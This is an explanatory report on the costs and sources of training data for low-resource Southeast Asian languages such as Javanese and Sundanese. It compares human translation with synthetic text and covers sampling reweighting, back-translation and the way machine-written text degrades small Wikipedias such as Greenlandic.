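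Real text is not always better than synthetic text. When Kamath and Vajjala trained models to recognise names, GPT-4's sentences usually worked considerably better than a similar number from WikiANN, a collection of automatically labelled Wikipedia text.

### What people cost in Southeast Asian languages

Han and colleagues paid professional translators $0.16 per word for DeepSEA's mathematics problems. At that rate, translating a million words into Sundanese would cost $160,000. DeepSeek-V3.1 could translate the same amount for $4.23, assuming the English text makes 1.5 million tokens and the Sundanese version makes 2 million. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) lists the model's price as $0.58 per million input tokens and $1.68 per million output tokens.

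Running an open model also takes little computing time. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a project that used Gemma 4 31B to translate training text into twelve languages. The translation took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor per million English tokens, before quality checks. Gemma also graded its own translations, and the project kept those that scored at least 75 out of 100. The paper acknowledges that a model may favour its own work.

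Paying people to write most of a training set is unrealistic at these prices. The full Javanese training set for the Kakugo assistant cost less than $50, which would buy about 300 professionally translated words. But small amounts of human writing can help a great deal. The 45 example texts that one speaker wrote for Sinanta and colleagues total roughly 625 words, which would cost about $100 at DeepSEA's rate, and a teacher model can reuse them in thousands of prompts. Native speakers' test questions in Sundanese cost a little over a dollar each, and a team can reuse them to test every model it trains.

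No published experiment appears to have compared human and synthetic training data at equal cost in Javanese or Sundanese. The English results suggest that a team with a few hundred dollars should generate most of its data. Whether another $10,000 would be better spent on native speakers depends on how soon the teacher model's mistakes limit the student model, which nobody has measured in these languages.

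### Books and other existing text

Using existing text avoids the cost of writing new text, but somebody still has to find it, clean it and get permission to use it. The usual web collections cover few languages. *NusaBERT* (2024), a project to extend an Indonesian model to regional languages, found that several of the largest collections include only three of Indonesia's languages: Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. By combining sources, the project also covered languages such as Acehnese, Balinese, Buginese, Gorontalo and Nias.

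Schoolbooks and storybooks are a promising addition. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which collects text suitable for children, found books in Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese, Buginese, Makassarese, Minangkabau and Acehnese in a repository run by Indonesia's education ministry. Such books probably contain more everyday words than the Bible translations that dominate web text in many small languages, but they may not provide enough text to pretrain a model.

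Developers can also make more use of the text they have. In *IndoNLG*, Javanese and Sundanese together made up about 1% of the words. The team changed each language's share with this formula, where *p* is its original share and *q* the new one:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{0.7}}{\sum_j p_j^{0.7}}$$

An exponent of 1 would leave the shares unchanged, and an exponent of 0 would make them all equal. With 0.7, the two languages rose to about 3%. The model was therefore trained on the same sentences about three times as often, but this added no new words.

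Owen and colleagues alternated sentences in different languages in Komodo's training text, using combinations of English, Indonesian and the eleven regional languages. They hoped the model would connect words with the same meaning. They did not compare this method with ordinary continued pretraining, so the effect of alternating languages is unclear.

Sahabat-AI's improvement on Gemma 2 in Aji and Cohn's tests is the clearest evidence that continued pretraining helps in these languages. But Sahabat-AI's training also included instruction tuning, and GoTo doesn't say how much of the pretraining text was written by people, so real text may not account for all of the improvement. The Basque experiments are better evidence that real text helps, because they measured its effect separately.

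Real text can also improve synthetic data through back-translation, in which the student model learns to produce real sentences from machine-translated input, so the machine's mistakes stay in the input. *BYOL* (2026) describes how to do this for languages with very little text. A developer trains a simple translator from the language into English on the few existing translation pairs, then uses it to translate real sentences.

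### Machine-written text on the web

The low price of synthetic text also creates a longer-term problem. At DeepSeek-V3.1's price, anyone could spend about $240, excluding the cost of prompts, to generate as much Sundanese text as the Goldfish project found. If people published that text without a label, half of the Sundanese in the next web collection could come from a model.

Bad machine translation has already damaged small Wikipedias. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them contributed to its Wikipedia over two decades. According to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a copy of the decision to close it, most articles were short or unintelligible. Early translation programs and later tools such as Google Translate had filled many of them with nonsense. Eurac Research's *Greenland* adds that some pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who couldn't read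 it. It warns that bad translations can become training text for the next models, which then produce more bad translations.

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) notes that the Swedish edition and the edition in Cebuano, one of DeepSEA's low-resource languages, contain millions of automatically generated pages. Most came from a program that filled in sentence templates, so they may be grammatical, but a model learns little from reading the same sentence about thousands of different places.

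These cases show that machine-written text can take over a small Wikipedia, but nobody has measured how much worse it made later models. The risk to models is still greater in small languages than in English, because many of them have little text on the web apart from Wikipedia and the Bible. A few thousand bad articles could make up much of a Greenlandic collection, while they would be a tiny share of an English one.

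Such text is hard to filter out. One detection program flagged 57 Italian Wikipedia articles by a single contributor as AI-generated, while another did not. The contributor had in fact translated them from French. Detectors will probably do worse in Sundanese because there is less human writing to train them on. Developers can restrict a collection to pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the collection would still include older machine translations and template pages, and would leave out everything Sundanese speakers have written since.
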